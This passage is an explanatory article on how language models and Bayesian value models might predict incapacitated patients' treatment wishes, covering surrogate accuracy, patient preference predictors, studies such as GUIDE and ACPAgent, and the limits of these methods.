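# Inferring a person's values with language models, and whether the result matches what the person would want

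## Deciding for patients who can no longer say what they want

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use a person's ratings, choices and objections to predict what they would choose in a situation they never discussed. In the leading use, which is medical, a patient answers questions about their priorities while they still can. Doctors and relatives consult the resulting system later, when the patient is unconscious or confused and someone has to decide about a ventilator or a feeding tube. Researchers want to know how often such predictions are right. They also disagree about what "right" means, because a system could predict every answer a person gives on a questionnaire and still be wrong about what they would want when the decision has to be made.

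That disagreement depends on what a few ordinary words mean. A *value* is something a person cares about across many situations, such as staying mentally alert or not becoming a burden to their children. A *preference* ranks particular options, such as having an operation over going without it. A *stated preference* is what a person says they would choose or rates as important, as opposed to what they do. These can conflict. For example, someone may value independence, write on a form that they would refuse a ventilator, and then accept one when they cannot breathe.

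### Capacity and advance directives

Treatment normally requires the patient's consent, and only a patient with *decision-making capacity* can give it. Capacity is the ability to understand the options, weigh them and communicate a choice. Patients can lose it temporarily, as in delirium, or permanently, as in advanced dementia. Capacity also depends on the decision. *It changes your mind*, an article on dementia and decisions by proxy, describes a person who cannot handle complex finances but is entirely capable of deciding how to spend the afternoon. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults lack capacity when a key decision is due, as do an average of 40 to 45% of psychiatric inpatients.

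*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who collapsed at home in cardiac arrest. She survived with severe brain damage. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state, and her doctors and family had to decide whether to continue feeding her artificially or let her die. Her husband and her parents disagreed strongly about what she would have wanted, and she had left nothing in writing.

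What S lacked was an *advance directive*, a document in which a person records treatment wishes for a time when they cannot express them. American law has encouraged these for decades. The *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* court cases helped to secure a right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, and the Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 required that patients hear about the option, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) recount in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

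Many people never write one, and some have never considered the matter. In the survey of older patients in *Older patients and intensive care*, 35.7% had never thought about life-sustaining measures, and 73.1% would have preferred to hand the decision to someone else. (Those were the patients well enough to answer; about half were not.)

A completed directive can still fail to cover the situation that arises. Some standard forms name a condition, such as coma or Alzheimer's disease, and ask which treatments the person would accept in it. Rid and Wendler (2014) point out in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* that a scenario may say the Alzheimer's disease is incurable but give no prognosis after surgery for a life-threatening gallbladder infection, which most people would want to know before answering. People also change their minds after signing, a limitation that the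 NBER, an American economics research organization, lists in *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*.

### Surrogates and substituted judgment

When no directive settles the question, a *surrogate*, usually a relative, decides. Some patients name their surrogate in advance. For the rest, most US states rank relatives in a fixed order, though Michigan and some others have no such automatic rule, according to *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation.

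In many countries, the law and clinical practice require surrogates to use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if able, even when the surrogate thinks another choice would be better for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 article on extending these tools to children, separates the standard into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances with capacity intact, and a moral claim, that the right decision is the one matching the answer. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) gives a plainer bedside version of the question, which most clinical ethicists have asked themselves: "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" Philosophers dispute whether that question always has an answer.

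Funer and Hempeler rank the standards that surrogates should follow. Surrogates should first follow wishes the patient actually expressed, in a directive or in conversation. If there are none, they should use substituted judgment, which means working out what the patient presumably would have wanted from the patient's values, past choices and remarks. They should turn to the patient's best interests, meaning what a reasonable person would choose, only if they have no such evidence. A computer prediction, however accurate, counts as a presumed wish, so a clear directive outranks it.

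Making decisions for a patient is hard on surrogates. *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients* reports that about 19% of surrogates in intensive care have moderate to severe regrets long afterwards.

### How well relatives predict

The usual argument for relying on family is that they know the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) is a systematic review of 16 studies that tested this. Unconscious patients can't say whether a prediction is correct, so the studies used patients who could still speak, along with their surrogates. Patients read hypothetical scenarios and said which treatments they would want, while their surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, the patient had a major stroke and was in a coma on a breathing machine, with recovery unlikely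 after some months, and the question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped.

In all, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired responses to 151 scenarios, more than nine in ten of which involved an intervention that would save or sustain life. Surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the matter with the patient beforehand did not improve accuracy. Later research has not changed these findings much. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites work in which taking part in advance care planning did not predict how accurately people reported their partner's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues also cite several studies in which doctors did worse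 than relatives.

The 68% figure comes from calm people answering questions about hypothetical illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that it overstates surrogates' accuracy in real cases, where they have to absorb medical facts under stress and grief. It also measures agreement with what the patient said in advance, since nothing else was available to measure.

Part of the error seems to come from surrogates assuming that the patient wants what they would want. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they themselves would. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*,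 found that when a patient's wishes were unclear, people tended to choose the treatment they would want themselves.

Nicholas returned to the question in a larger experiment, published in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 American adults each read two invented cases of an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness, one with dementia and one without. The researchers varied at random what the patient's directive contained, among other details. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, the university's own account, gives the share of cases in which people recommended life-sustaining treatment:

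| The patient's directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| In favor of life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| In favor of comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Directives clearly affected what respondents recommended, but most still did not recommend life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia who had asked for it in writing. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that respondents who would want such treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient. The respondents were members of the public judging strangers, and the cases left out the chance of survival and the severity of the dementia. Some of the gap between the two columns may therefore reflect reasonable guesses about prognosis. Such guesses do not explain well the influence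 of respondents' own preferences, which contain no information about the patient.

### The patient preference predictor

If relatives are right about a patient's wishes two times in three, a statistical method might match them. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tried a very simple one. Opinion surveys had shown that most Americans regard life without the ability to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many people would accept treatment for even a 1% chance of an acceptable outcome. The method therefore predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering those three abilities, and would refuse it otherwise. Where a scenario gave no numbers, the researchers went by whether its wording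 was hopeful or bleak.

They then scored the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. If 80% of patients had refused treatment in a scenario and the rule predicted refusal, it scored 80% on that scenario. Overall, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% on the same scenarios. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the usable scenarios were the easier ones, about familiar things like coma and resuscitation. The rule used no information about the individual, not even age or sex, yet surrogates, including spouses who had known the patient for decades, had no measurable advantage over it. Guessing the majority view is therefore a useful baseline for judging more sophisticated systems.

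Rid and Wendler turned the idea into a plan for a full *patient preference predictor* (PPP), a statistical tool that predicts a patient's treatment choice from the choices of similar people. It would rest on a representative survey of roughly 110 to 130 questions. Most ask for facts about the respondent, such as age, religion, health and experience of hospitals. Six ask about general goals, such as being free of pain even if less mentally aware, which come close to values in the sense above. The rest ask about treatment preferences. To avoid the gallbladder problem, they specify how impaired the patient already is, how burdensome the treatment is, what state it would probably leave the patient in, how likely that state is and how long it would last. Analysts would then work out which characteristics go with which choices. For a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious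 after a head injury, the PPP would estimate what she would most likely choose, and her doctors and family would weigh that estimate when deciding together.

Critics objected to the kind of evidence that patient preference predictors (PPPs) use. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compared it to the evidence in a legal puzzle. Suppose a bus hits a pedestrian in a town where one company owns nearly all the buses. Many lawyers hold that the company's share of the buses cannot by itself make it liable, however large that share is. Sharadin concluded that anyone who takes this problem seriously in court should also worry about it when using PPPs to decide for patients. John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, likewise found the use of a PPP in life-or-death cases ethically troubling. In the strong form of this view, as Earp and colleagues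 summarize it, a decision on a patient's behalf should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have taken into account.

A PPP might indicate that most young women of S's background would refuse tube feeding. One objection is that S might have been an exception, and better data could reduce that error. A separate objection, which greater accuracy would not answer, is that even a correct prediction would rest on her age and insurance status, which she would probably not have given as her reasons. A defender of the PPP can reply that her age is only evidence of what she would choose, and that nobody claims it is her reason. But a person may still not want strangers' answers to decide whether she lives.

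### The personalized version

Earp and colleagues, a group that includes both Rid and Wendler, proposed a different design in response to the second complaint. Their *personalized patient preference predictor* (P4) is a language model adapted to one person in order to predict that person's treatment choices. It could draw on the person's emails, blog posts and medical records, or on their answers to a questionnaire or a series of forced choices between competing goods. Relatives could fill gaps. Such a system might show that S, unlike most women of her age, would have wanted feeding to continue. It might also cover more situations than a PPP, which works best on the cases in its survey, because a person's writing contains reasons that apply beyond any one case.

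Some proponents argue that a machine need not appreciate a patient's reasons, since nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him last month, without really grasping why she felt that way, few would accuse him of disrespecting her. These proponents concede more to the objection that people may have wishes about the method itself and might not want a decade of social media posts treated as evidence of what they want. They propose letting people choose which sources the model uses, or refuse its use altogether.

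The P4 was hypothetical in 2024, and the evidence for it came from other tasks. Language models could predict people's film ratings and survey answers, and a model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings gave convincingly Dennett-like replies to new questions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that their prototype is unfinished, but that another team has used somewhat different machine-learning methods to build one that does about as well as human surrogates.

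The P4 depends on group data more than its name suggests. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people before it processes any of S's. If S never wrote about feeding tubes or related subjects, the prediction has to come largely from what other people have written. One of the versions that Earp and colleagues list uses group data deliberately, starting with a model trained on population surveys and then adding the individual's material.

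### Fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on text by repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the word that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. Given some text, called the *prompt*, it produces a continuation piece by piece. There are two main ways to make it predict for a particular person.

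*Fine-tuning* continues training the model on the patient's text, which changes its weights. Earp and colleagues describe it as exposing the last few layers of the network to the new material. Other methods adjust all the weights, or add a small new set and train only those. Developers can give some sources more influence by repeating them more often during training, for instance medical questionnaires more often than shopping history. Each patient then has a separate model, or at least a separate set of weights.

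*Prompting* puts the person's answers in the prompt, ahead of the question, without changing the model's weights. For example, a prompt might include a patient's rating of 9 out of 10 for mental alertness and her statement that she would refuse months on a ventilator, followed by the question of whether she would accept dialysis.

Fine-tuning and prompting differ greatly in practice for a patient who can spare an hour for questions. Fine-tuning generally needs a lot of text, has to be repeated when the patient changes their mind, and leaves no readable record of what the model learned. A prompt can work with a handful of answers, and the patient can read it and cross things out, but the results are sensitive to its wording. Sharadin, whom Earp and colleagues quote, notes that politeness and word choice regularly change how well a model performs, though they should make no difference. Fine-tuned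 models also take prompts, so they have the same problem.

### The same task in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, study this task as *value learning*. The system infers what people want from what they say and do, because nobody can write all of it down as a goal in advance. A capable system that pursues an incomplete goal can harm things people care about that the goal omits. An advance directive fails in a similar way when the patient develops an illness they did not foresee. In both settings, the alternative is a *value model*, the system's representation of one person's priorities as text, numerical weights or a probability distribution over weights.

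Earp and colleagues cite the alignment literature as grounds for thinking a P4 can work, but it supports them only partly. Much of that research aims at values that people share, and the usual method of training chatbots pools the judgments of many raters, which makes it more like the PPP. A smaller part of the research deals with fitting a model to one individual. A patient in S's condition also can't object to a bad answer and try again, as a chatbot user can, so any mistake in the value model has to be found while the patient can still dispute it.

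## Turning ratings and choices into a model of a person's priorities

*Elicitation*, or asking questions to learn a person's preferences, produces different kinds of answers. A patient might rate mental alertness 9 out of 10, refuse one hypothetical treatment, accept another, and add that she dreads dying in a hospital. A value model must combine these answers to predict her next decision. The three forms of value model (text, weights, and a probability distribution over weights) differ mainly in how easily the patient can check them and how they handle uncertainty.

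### Written profiles

The simplest value model is a paragraph of text in the prompt. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) includes the instruction its researchers used to produce one. The language model receives any earlier summary of the person's preferences and a list of past choices, each with the request, the item the person chose and the item they rejected. It must then write a new summary that merges the old one with the new evidence, "removing conflicting parts". In a second prompt, a model receives the finished summary and two new options, and must predict which one the person would prefer.

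A profile of a patient's values can be as short as one sentence. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four language models descriptions of clinical cases, each with a first-person statement from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". There were twelve statements, one for each end of the scale on six values, including risk tolerance and cost sensitivity. A control version had no stated preferences. The models gave a recommendation and scored how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, which allowed the researchers to measure how much the patient's statement changed the recommendation.

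A written profile is easy for the patient to check, and it can include reasons and exceptions that are hard to express in numbers, for instance that she would put up with almost anything until her grandson is born. Using text also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, at least in shopping and entertainment. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies of recommendation systems find that text profiles do about as well as conventional numerical ones, and sometimes better.

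But a description in words doesn't specify how much of one thing a person would give up for another. "She puts comfort before longevity" doesn't settle whether she would accept a month of nausea for an extra year. The language model has to fill in the missing amount every time it makes a prediction, and the amount may differ from one prediction to the next. The instruction to remove conflicting parts can also discard important information. If a patient accepted dialysis on Monday and refused it on Thursday, that conflict may be the most important thing in the record.

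### Weights and the logistic formula

Numerical weights make the amounts explicit. The usual starting point is a *utility*, a score for how good an option is by the person's own priorities, computed as a weighted sum of the option's attributes:

$$U(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Kx_K$$

Here $x_1$ is how much of the first attribute the option provides, and $w_1$ is how much the person cares about each unit of it.

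Take an invented patient who cares about two things, extra months of life ($L$) and the added burden of treatment ($B$, from 0 to 10). The utility of a treatment is then

$$U = w_L L - w_B B$$

and refusing treatment, which adds neither months nor burden, has a utility of zero. Suppose there are two candidate value models for her. "Longevity first" has $w_L = 0.5$ and $w_B = 0.3$. "Comfort first" has $w_L = 0.2$ and $w_B = 0.6$.

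The ratio of the weights is the number of extra months of life needed to make up for one point of burden. This is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 months under "longevity first" and 3 months under "comfort first". A treatment with a burden of 5 therefore has to add at least 3 months to be worthwhile under "longevity first" and at least 15 under "comfort first".

A *rated trade-off* is a person's numerical answer to how much of one good they would give up for another, so it gives this ratio directly. If the patient says that each point of burden would have to bring her two more months, she has put $w_B$ at twice $w_L$. A rating of 9 out of 10 for comfort is much less informative, since she might give longevity a 9 too. Asking for the weights would be even worse, because weights have no natural units and a person would have no basis for choosing their size (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026, *Agentic-Priors*). Arcanjo,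 Li and Stein instead ask for quantities such as how much a traveler would pay to save an hour, and convert the answers into weights.

People don't always choose the option with the higher utility. They get tired, misread a question, or care about something the model leaves out. The standard way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry* model, which turns the difference in utility between options $a$ and $b$ into a probability of choosing $a$:

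$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{U(a)}}{e^{U(a)} + e^{U(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(a)-U(b))}}$$

The right-hand side is the *logistic* function. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a utility advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Doubling all the weights leaves the exchange rate between months and burden unchanged but moves every probability other than 50% closer to 0 or 1. So the ratios of the weights describe a person's priorities, and their overall size describes how reliably the person acts on them.

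A program can learn weights from a person's choices by finding the ones that make those choices most probable. But many different sets of weights may fit equally well. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that small classes had something to do with it, but in a standard preference model, Brown's earlier place in the alphabet is an equally plausible reason if the data include alphabetical order. A patient who refuses chemotherapy might likewise object to the nausea, the travel, the cost or the doctor.

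They address this by restricting the model to a few sensible attributes. A language model writes reasons for choosing either side of many pairs of options, then condenses the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. The program learns weights for only those dimensions. In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, participants made 20 choices. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

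Plain labels also let people correct a numerical model. Some participants saw the model's guesses after each choice and could remove wrong guesses or change a guess's strength. On dilemmas, both corrections improved accuracy further, by 4.5 and 2.3 points. On films, changing the strength added 2.6 points and removing guesses added nothing, although participants still preferred the profile that included their removals.

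### Bayes' rule and the invented patient

A single set of weights contains no record of how much evidence stands behind it. Weights fitted to one answer look exactly like weights fitted to a hundred. The third form of value model deals with this by keeping many candidate sets of weights and giving each a probability. The probability before an answer is the *prior*, and the probability after taking the answer into account is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

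$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(D \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

$P(w)$ is the prior for a set of weights $w$, and the *likelihood*, $P(D \mid w)$, is the probability that someone with those weights would give the answer $D$. The denominator adds up $P(D \mid w)P(w)$ for every candidate set of weights, so that the posteriors sum to 1.

Suppose nobody knows anything about the invented patient yet, so each candidate has a prior of 0.5. A doctor describes a treatment that would give her 6 more months at a burden of 5, and she refuses it.

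| | Longevity first | Comfort first |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the treatment | 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.8 |
| Probability of accepting | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Probability of refusing | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Prior × probability of refusing | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.43 |
| Posterior | 0.09 ÷ 0.52 = 0.17 | 0.43 ÷ 0.52 = 0.83 |

One refusal raises the probability of "comfort first" from 0.5 to about 0.83. "Longevity first" keeps a probability of about 0.17, because someone with those priorities would still sometimes refuse such a treatment. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites this tolerance for inconsistent answers as one of the main reasons to use Bayes' rule. Some older methods discard every set of weights that conflicts with an answer, so one mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the correct set.

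The model then averages predictions over the candidates. The predicted chance that she would accept this treatment falls from 0.48 before the refusal to 0.26 after it. Using only the leading candidate would give 0.14, which is more confidence than one answer justifies.

The result is only as reliable as the formula's assumptions. The formula gives a twelfth month of life the same value as the first. It also treats answers as independent once the weights are fixed, so three refusals during one bad afternoon count as three separate pieces of evidence. It divides all the posterior probability among the candidates the developer included. If the patient refused because the treatment would keep her away from home, neither candidate is right, but the model still shifts strongly toward "comfort first".

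Real systems consider far more than two candidates. When the weights can take any value, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral with no exact solution, so programs have to approximate it. Wang and colleagues do this in under a second, so speed need not be an obstacle in an interview. A bigger obstacle is that few people could check a probability distribution over ten weights unless someone translated it into sentences about them that they could dispute.

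### Where the prior comes from

The prior's even split between the two candidates was arbitrary, and the prior has a lot of influence when there are only a few answers. Surveys of similar people, which are used to build patient preference predictors, could supply a better prior. Where no survey exists, a language model might supply one.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven sets of choice data about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. A fairly small language model, Qwen3-32B, received a short profile of each person (such as age, income and purpose of the trip) and estimated that person's trade-offs. The researchers centered a prior on these estimates, then updated it with the person's recorded choices. Before any updates, this prior predicted choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior with no information.

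They also worked out how many people one would have to survey to get an equally good prior. On a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, the number was between 6 and 40, depending on the dataset. On plain accuracy, it was at most about 6 for every dataset except the one on beer. Leaving out the personal profile made little difference on most datasets, so the language model mostly contributed knowledge of how people in general make such choices. A medical prior from a language model would probably also be a rough population average, and the patient's own answers would have to adjust it to her priorities.

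When asked for a plausible range around each estimate, the language model also gave ranges that were far too narrow. The researchers had to widen them about sixteenfold before the value model learned from new choices at a reasonable speed. With a prior as narrow as the stated ranges, a patient could refuse one treatment after another and the value model would hardly change. The researchers eventually ignored the ranges and set the prior's width by hand.

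### Leaving the updating to the language model

Instead of using formulas, a developer could put all the patient's answers in the prompt and have the language model make predictions directly from them. Arcanjo and colleagues compared this approach with the explicit Bayesian update. Given the same choices, direct prediction was never significantly better, and it was up to 18 points less accurate.

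Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how such predictions change as evidence comes in. A simulated traveler with hidden preferences chose among three flights in each of five rounds, and the system learned the choice after every round. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right about new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%, human volunteers in the same role improved from 39% to 47%, and several smaller models did not improve. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without Bayesian training fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A medical equivalent might be assuming that every patient wants to live as long as possible.

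Those models are old. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update, so the gap has probably narrowed. Arcanjo and colleagues' newer result also comes from a small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

Training can also narrow the gap. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to imitate the Bayesian program, including the wrong guesses it made in early rounds while it was still uncertain. The best of them reached 76% after five rounds, compared with 61% when they trained the same model on the traveler's correct choices instead.

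Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, then examined what the training had changed. They fitted simple statistical readouts to the models' internal activity and recovered estimates of the traveler's preferences from the middle layers. When they altered those estimates, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations shifted partway in the expected direction. A language model can therefore carry something like a posterior inside it, but a patient would have no practical way to inspect it, since reading it took a research team with access to the network's internals.

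### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) uses a language model to interpret what people write and to phrase the questions, but it keeps its estimate of their preferences in an explicit posterior distribution outside the language model. The researchers built and tested it for choosing investment portfolios.

GUIDE keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. The weights apply to named dimensions such as risk or income, and each dimension is itself a weighted average of measurable features of a portfolio. Every answer, whatever its form, changes the probabilities of the same 200 candidates:

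- **Comparisons.** The person picks one of two portfolios, and GUIDE applies the logistic formula. It first doubles the difference in utility, which amounts to assuming that people choose fairly consistently. A similar formula handles questions about which of two dimensions matters more.
- **Free text.** A language model scores a statement on every dimension, positive or negative. In a medical version, "I can't stand being groggy" might score high on alertness and zero on everything else. GUIDE converts the scores into a change in each candidate's probability, with a limit on how far one remark can move the model.
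- **Firm rules.** Some statements, such as "nothing above 40% risk", set a boundary and don't describe a trade-off. If the person means a rule as a tendency, GUIDE lowers the probability of candidates that break it, in proportion to the size of the breach and the confidence in the rule. If the rule is absolute, GUIDE strikes out every option that violates it before making a recommendation, however well the option scores.

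Combining all three in one posterior is useful in medicine, where patients mix them freely. But the free-text step is less well grounded than the comparisons. The logistic formula predicts how often people with given weights choose each option, and researchers can test that prediction against real choices. The effect of a free-text remark depends on how a language model scores it, with no comparable prediction of how often people with given weights would say such a thing, so Tiwari and colleagues call the result a quasi-likelihood.

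GUIDE downgrades an absolute rule to a tendency if the person's choices keep violating it. That is sensible for an investor, but if a patient has written that she never wants a feeding tube, it would let a statistical pattern in her choices weaken her refusal, which normally outranks any prediction.

GUIDE partly addresses the problem of missing candidates. If someone mentions a concern that matches no existing dimension, the language model can propose a new one. The program adds it only if it corresponds to measurable features of the options and covers something new. For example, GUIDE could add a patient's wish to stay at home if the data included where each treatment takes place.

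The starting probabilities come from a national survey of American investors. A separate program searches the survey for patterns, such as older investors having shorter time horizons. A developer reads each pattern as a plain English sentence and approves, edits or rejects it. Readable labels can still mislead users about what the model has learned. In the researchers' example, a high weight on the dimension named "risk tolerance" favors *low*-risk portfolios.

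The test compared GUIDE with a version that could ask only for comparisons and with two earlier Bayesian systems, OPEN and PEBOL. It used five simulated investors, each with hidden weights, including an aggressive young investor and a cautious retiree. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions on their behalf. After each of 15 questions, every system recommended one of 75 portfolios. The researchers measured *regret*, the utility of the investor's best available portfolio minus the utility of the recommended one, and averaged it over 50 runs.

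| Questions asked | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, comparisons only | GUIDE, all question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

After five questions, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than that of either earlier system. Some of the difference may come from the language models, since GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other two ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. GUIDE's advantage was much less clear against language models that simply held a conversation and made a recommendation. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

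The full system also got worse after its early success. Its regret doubled between the fifth question and the fifteenth, while the version limited to comparisons improved until about the eighth and then held steady. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of a less-used type disturbed a posterior that already fitted well. GUIDE would normally stop before that point, but the result suggests that more answers, or more kinds of answers, don't always help.

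The survey data contributed less than the design suggests. The comparison-only version began with a regret of 0.442 without survey data or new dimensions, and 0.444 with survey data alone. Its starting regret fell to 0.279 only when the system could also discover new dimensions. This is encouraging for medicine, where good surveys are scarce, because it suggests that finding out what a person cares about matters more at first than knowing the survey averages.

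All of these results come from simulated investors whose true preferences were weighted sums, which is the form GUIDE assumes. GUIDE has not yet been tested with human subjects, and real people's preferences may not take that form.

### When the numbers come from the language model

In GUIDE, the person makes the comparisons. Other systems save the person's time by having a language model make them. The model receives a short description of the person and estimates, for example, how much they would pay for an item. The developer then fits a utility function to the estimates. This makes sense only if the model's answers to different questions are consistent with a single set of values.

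*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a language model's judgments about a user's preferences are consistent with one another. Each prompt briefly described what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel, such as a low fare. Some prompts asked for the most the user would pay for one item. Others presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to find the offers equally good.

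A language model's estimates of how much a user would pay for each option should agree with its estimates of how the user compares the options. Suppose the model estimates that a user would pay up to 300 dollars for flight A, which costs 250, and up to 420 dollars for flight B, which costs 400. Flight A then leaves the user 50 dollars better off and flight B only 20, so B would have to be 30 dollars cheaper to be equally good for the user. If the model directly estimates this price cut at 80 dollars, no set of values for the two flights can fit all its estimates.

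The researchers put 300 questions to each of six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and repeated every question 15 times. For each of nine user descriptions, they looked for the dollar values that best matched the model's average answers. They let each item take any value, so a poor match could not be due to a poor choice of attributes or an overly simple formula.

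None of the six models passed. Five were inconsistent for all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 27B was inconsistent for four. Qwen's remaining errors were not especially small, so it may have failed fewer tests mainly because its answers varied more between calls. With the best-fitting values, the remaining error averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The hotel figures are hard to compare with the others because the hotel questions had a different structure.

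The clearest conflict was between the two kinds of question, which gave detectably different answers in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the language model. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, the disagreement was large enough to reverse which offer the user supposedly preferred. Adding up small steps between two offers also failed to match the direct answer in many cases, though the gap was usually smaller. In a small extra test, cutting the same change into 8 or 16 steps produced larger errors than cutting it into two.

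For a medical system, the reversals are the most worrying result. If one developer asks a language model how many months of life a patient would give up to avoid a ventilator, and another asks it to compare two treatments, they could get opposite recommendations from the same description of the patient. Ford and colleagues tested prices rather than treatments, so it is unknown how often this would happen in medicine.

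Averaging many model calls removes random variation, but the answers to different types of question still conflict. Bayes' rule, as usually applied, doesn't resolve the conflict either, because it treats the differences as noise around one true set of weights. With enough answers, the posterior narrows around a compromise between them and looks like well-supported knowledge of the patient.

How much errors in these numbers affect a system depends on where it uses them. Arcanjo and colleagues' method uses them only to set the prior, which the person's real choices gradually override. GUIDE is more exposed to errors because it scores free text throughout the conversation, though nobody has run the same kind of test on its scoring. Ford and colleagues advise developers to repeat their test in the intended domain, prefer the more consistent language models and check the numbers against real people's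 judgments.

People are inconsistent too, and their stated willingness to pay depends on how a question is framed. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, so their results don't establish that language models are less consistent than people. If a patient gives two conflicting answers, we can at least ask her which one she stands by. We can ask a language model too, but its answer would be another estimate of what she would say.

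## Updating the model when the person disagrees

While a patient can still speak, she can tell a system that its prediction about her is wrong. The developer then has to decide what the system should learn from her correction. The weights in her value model may be wrong, but she may also have misunderstood the question or had a reason that will never apply again. ACPAgent, a prototype from Singapore, let people correct its predictions round by round, and its developers published every answer.

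### ACPAgent

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people trained ACPAgent to decide for them whether doctors should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. They were 41 to 68 years old. Six had had a life-limiting illness themselves, and 13 had seen one in close family or friends. Before starting, they watched a short video on advance care planning and received a fact sheet on CPR. According to the sheet, fewer than 17% of hospital patients survive CPR and go home, and it succeeds in fewer than 5% of people with end-stage chronic illness.

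Each participant then filled in three groups of settings. They picked the activities that made daily life worthwhile, such as work, exercise or time with loved ones. They chose from seven goals of care, including avoiding suffering, prolonging life and not being a burden. They also gave two ratings from 1 to 10 for how they would balance a longer life against pain and against financial cost. These ratings are less precise than the trade-off of two months per point of burden in the earlier example. A pain rating of 3 does not correspond to any number of months, so a program could not turn it into a ratio of weights.

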